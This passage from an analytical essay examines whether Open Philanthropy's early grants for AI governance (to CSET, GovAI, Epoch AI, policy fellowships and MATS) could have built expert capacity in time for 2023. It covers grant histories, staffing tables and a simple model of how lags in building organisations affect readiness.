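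On that question, Muehlhauser largely agreed with Green-Lowe's description. He wrote that most of the team's AI funding had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge rather than to advocacy for specific interventions, because the team remained very uncertain about the size of the risks, their timing and what would reduce them. He said his colleagues themselves spent almost no time advocating for particular policies.

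If part of the purpose was to avoid controversy, it failed. The reports of 2023 were about people in ordinary policy jobs, and the funder was accused of running a lobby although it paid for very little lobbying. The accusation may then have made advocacy harder to fund. In its email to CAIP, Open Philanthropy said money for groups that lobby was scarce partly because of tax rules and "heightened sensitivities". It added that several advocacy organisations were doing great work but didn't have enough donors to support them all.

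## How long early grants took to produce usable capacity

Capacity of any kind had to exist before governments asked for it. People who call the funding too slow generally assume that earlier or larger grants would have left more experts and organisations ready in 2023, the year of Britain's AI Safety Summit, the American executive order on AI and the first AI safety institutes. The histories of a few grantees allow a rough check of that assumption. Grants to people who already had the skills produced something useful within about two years, while a grantee that had to train people and build an institution around them took five or six.

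### CSET, which hired experienced people

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to create CSET. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* presented it at launch as the biggest American centre for AI and policy. Its founders were already senior. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, and the lead analyst had been the main specialist on Chinese science at the CIA's open-source branch.

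A team like that needed little preparation. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in November 2019, ten months after the center launched. In 2020 CSET published issue briefs on the advanced chipmaking workforce and on the importance of data to military AI. GovAI's annual report lists them because some of their authors were also GovAI affiliates.

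Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that its grant to CSET might be premature, because the risks of advanced AI were still speculative and useful advice about them was hard to give. It also worried that CSET might draw officials' attention to AI too early and so bring on harmful regulation. This was an example of Muehlhauser's uncertainty about doing harm, and he had investigated the grant himself. Open Philanthropy went ahead because it trusted CSET to communicate carefully and expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly.

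Two more grants in 2021 funded CSET for the whole of 2023. Open Philanthropy's grant pages date from before the surge and include no staff numbers, but the careers of CSET's founders indicate some of what it could offer. Matheny left for the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND the next year. Ben Buchanan, a founding fellow, was the White House's special adviser on AI when the executive order came out. Both had strong credentials before 2019, so it is hard to know how much CSET added to what they could do for a government.

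CSET is also a poor guide to what more money would have bought. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny combined his qualities "to a unique degree", and that the grant was the best chance it expected for some time to fill the gap in advice to policymakers. A funder with twice the budget in 2019 would still have needed to find another person like him.

### GovAI, which trained its own

GovAI began with much less. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records a July 2017 grant of $299,320 for Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, to hire two research assistants and pay for travel and conferences. In 2018, after Dafoe moved to Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended £323,646 (about $430,000) for the same work. In 2020 it added $450,000, which GovAI planned to spend on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The three grants total about $1.18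 million, or roughly $270,000 a year over the four and a half years before the next grant, in December 2021. That is about a fifteenth of what GovAI spent in 2023. Other donors and its host, the Future of Humanity Institute, also supported GovAI in those years.

| Year | Staff | Fellows on its three-month programmes | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 researchers, 1.5 project managers | – | Over 10 pieces |
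| 2020 | 9 core researchers, 21 affiliates | – | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications |
| 2022 | – | 12 | – |
| 2023 | 25 people by May 2024 | 24 | Over 60 pieces, January 2023 to March 2024 |
| 2024 | – | 37 | – |

The figures come from GovAI's annual reports, and the counting method changed from year to year. For example, the last staff figure includes operations staff and some academics whom GovAI did not employ.

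GovAI published quickly. It reported that over 50 news outlets covered its 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and that Dafoe spoke at a hearing of a European Parliament subcommittee that year. Officials could get more practical help from it only later. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, in 2023 it wrote memos for British policymakers, lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and spoke at the summit. Its researchers also helped write a paper on regulating the most advanced AI models, which expert witnesses cited in testimony to both the House and the Senate.

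It isn't clear that more money would have sped this up. In 2018 GovAI had many applicants, and Open Philanthropy had just awarded its host institute £13.3 million for all of the institute's work. Yet the core research team grew only from five to nine in two years. GovAI wrote in 2018 that it was working with the institute's operations staff to expand its hiring capacity, so part of the problem was administrative.

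GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Garfinkel, who became acting director, wrote that the move took several months of hard work, particularly by three senior staff, who also had to find a new legal host and raise $3.8 million. The move gave GovAI more freedom in hiring, fundraising and starting programmes. Its December 2021 grant was partly for training newcomers, and the number of fellows doubled between 2022 and 2023. The new freedom, the larger grant and the growing interest in AI came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. If the university was the main obstacle, the most useful grant in 2019 might have been one to pay for GovAI's departure.

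Training people also took time. Lennart Heim joined GovAI as a winter fellow with limited experience, then became a research scholar and later a staff researcher. Within two years, policymakers regularly sought his advice on controlling the supply of computing power. He then left to lead a team at RAND. GovAI used Heim's career to advertise itself, so most fellows probably took longer. Even at his pace, someone would have had to start by mid-2021 to be as useful by mid-2023. The larger classes of 2023 started too late to help with that year's events, except by doing work that beginners could do.

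GovAI, which had been working on the subject since 2016, told its donors that it was better placed than any other nonprofit to meet the moment. But the director's note in the same report conceded that institutions were unsure what to do, that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply", and that governments and companies were struggling to hire experts. GovAI still hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington during 2024, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a larger presence there as a plan for 2026. Critics of the funders' pace would expect this demand for more people and proposals in 2023, but part of the shortage was in drafting policy and working in Washington, which more grants for research in Oxford would not have fixed.

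### Two that started in 2022

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, opened in April 2022. According to its *2022 impact report*, it had received $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy and had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time workers. It didn't have to set up its own office because Rethink Priorities supported its operations.

By the following year Epoch was useful to governments. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* lists 19 pieces of research and consultations with the British department and the European Commission's research centre. The British government discussed Epoch's work in its paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. When the American executive order set reporting requirements for AI models, Epoch could check them against its database of over 800 systems, and found that one protein model was already above the threshold. Epoch had chosen, partly by luck, a subject that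 regulators suddenly needed. It was also quick because its researchers had probably begun some of the work before it opened, as a major paper on the growth of computing power appeared in its first year.

Policy fellowships were as quick. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 in funding in January 2022 to train a group of fellows and match them with full-time posts in AI or biosecurity policy. Open Philanthropy ran this programme itself, and the hosts included think tanks such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funds, runs a similar fellowship. It trains subject experts and places them in the federal government or think tanks, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

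Horizon had over a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in 2023, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet relaying a Politico report. That year's new fellows began work in the summer, months before the executive order. Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

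A fellowship can work this fast because the experts and the offices that take them already exist. For the same reason, a funder can expand one only as far as the supply of trained experts allows. Horizon's speed also had a drawback, because press reports about its fellows led to the complaint that Open Philanthropy had too much influence in Washington.

### MATS, the funder's own example

MATS, Berger's example of a grant that compounded, received its first $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019, when it was a side project of some students linked to a Stanford initiative on existential risk. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme was still small when a later grant of $709,567 paid for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their work. By March 2026 it had a few dozen full-time staff and ran several cohorts a year, of around 100 scholars, and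 it reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

Its courses for technical researchers last ten to twelve weeks. Berger thinks its alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes, so it did help governments that wanted to test AI models, but it did little for legislators who needed a bill. The growth he describes also runs to 2026, three years after funders were supposedly caught unready. GovAI's fellowship is a closer comparison for governance, and it grew from a first cohort of four to 37 fellows in 2024.

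### Measuring the lag

The table gives the time from the first grant to the first clear use of the work. The ranges are wide because most of the annual reports give only the year of an event.

| Grantee | First grant | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | Issue briefs, 2020 | 1 to 2 years |
| GovAI | July 2017 | Widely covered reports, 2018 | ½ to 1½ years |
| GovAI | July 2017 | Memos and staff for the British government, 2023 | 5½ to 6½ years |
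| Epoch AI | 2022 | Evidence for British and European officials, 2023 | Under 2 years |
| Policy fellowships | January 2022 | Over a dozen fellows in Washington, 2023 | 1 to 2 years |

All these times understate how long it took to build capacity, because the people had often spent years acquiring their skills before the grant. GovAI's long lag also partly reflects demand. Britain had no AI safety summit to advise on before 2023, so GovAI might have been ready a year or two earlier without anyone noticing.

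An invented example shows what the lags mean for a funder. Suppose a policy group will eventually have ten staff and takes three years to get there, adding people at a steady rate. In July 2023 a group funded in July 2020 has

10 × 3/3 = 10 staff,

and a group funded in July 2022 has

10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 staff.

The gap in accumulated experience is wider. By then the older group has worked ½ × 3 × 10 = 15 person-years and the newer one about 1.7, a ninth as much. If contacts with officials depend on time spent in Washington, this gap may matter more than the first. In the next table, only the time a group takes to mature changes.

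| Years to reach ten staff | Staff in July 2023 if funded in July 2020 | Staff in July 2023 if funded in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.7 |

For groups that mature within a year, expanding in 2022 was soon enough. For groups that need two or three years, a funder who waited until 2022 had a third to a half of the capacity in 2023 that it would have had by expanding in 2020. A group as slow as GovAI would have been only half-grown in 2023 even with money from 2020. Open Philanthropy started a group that slow in 2017, but on a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars a year. It sharply increased its governance grants in the first half of 2022, which suited groups like Epoch much better than it suited new institutions.

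Training the funder's own staff adds to the delay. Muehlhauser's recent recruits needed up to eighteen months to learn the work. If a new grantmaker takes that long and then finds a founder whose group needs three years to mature, the total is four and a half years, so a group that was mature in mid-2023 would have needed a grantmaker who started at the beginning of 2019. This estimate is too pessimistic, since new grantmakers make some grants while they learn. But the hiring that Muehlhauser wishes he had done by 2021 would probably have added more capacity in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, except through fellowships and grants to people who were ready to start.

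### Grantees that stayed small, and the world nobody saw

The organisations above are still running, and people know their histories because they succeeded. Other early grantees grew slowly or disappeared from view. AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI, received its first grant in December 2016. The Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's grant pages, lists a renewal of $100,000 over two years, which is less per year than many single salaries. According to Stewart and Grace (2022), AI Impacts had two full-time staff at the start of 2022 and seven by the end, chosen from more than 250 applicants. The small group still did useful work, including a survey of AI researchers, written with GovAI's Dafoe and others, that was among the most discussed academic articles of 2017. It may have stayed small because it lacked money or because its founders preferred it that way.

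The Future of Life Institute received its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2015 and three more by 2018, but its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes it as largely run by volunteers, with "a bare handful of staff", until 2021. In 2023 it organised the open letter calling for a pause. Small early grants may have helped these two groups survive, but they did not make them grow, and the groups became much larger only in 2021 and 2022.

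Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings. That was five times the size of Dafoe's grant at Yale two months later, yet Dafoe's group became the leading centre. Berger's essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review names only one AI grantee, MATS. UCLA's absence from the essay doesn't mean its programme failed, but a reader who knows only the funder's chosen examples can't estimate how often early grants succeeded.

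A successful grantee's host institution can still fail. GovAI had left the Future of Humanity Institute by the time the institute closed in April 2024, but a larger grant to the institute in 2020 would have paid for capacity inside an organisation that had less than four years left.

Failures change the value of early funding. Suppose that only three in ten of the groups in the example above ever mature and the rest produce nothing. The expected staff per grant in July 2023 is then

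0.3 × 10 = 3 if funded in 2020, and
0.3 × 3.3 = 1 if funded in 2022.

When failed groups are counted, early funding still yields three times as much as later funding, but the gain per grant falls from 6.7 staff to 2. Looking only at survivors therefore overstates how many more people an early start would have made ready, but not the ratio between early and late funding. An early start also gives a funder who sees a group fail in 2021 time to back another, which this calculation leaves out.

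Early grants can also fail to produce readiness even when the grantees do well, because governments decide whether to use what a field offers them. Berger considers biosecurity a mixed case, and most of the reforms he thinks necessary still haven't happened since COVID-19.

Adding up the organisations doesn't show how much capacity faster funding would have produced by 2023, because they drew on the same people. Toner moved from Open Philanthropy to CSET, a GovAI affiliate co-wrote CSET's brief on chip workers, and Heim went from GovAI to RAND. If the number of capable people was fixed in 2020, three more policy groups would mostly have hired from one another. If new groups would have attracted lawyers, civil servants and engineers who had never considered the field, the gain could have been large. GovAI had many applicants in 2018, which suggests there were more people to draw in, but most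 of them would still have needed training.
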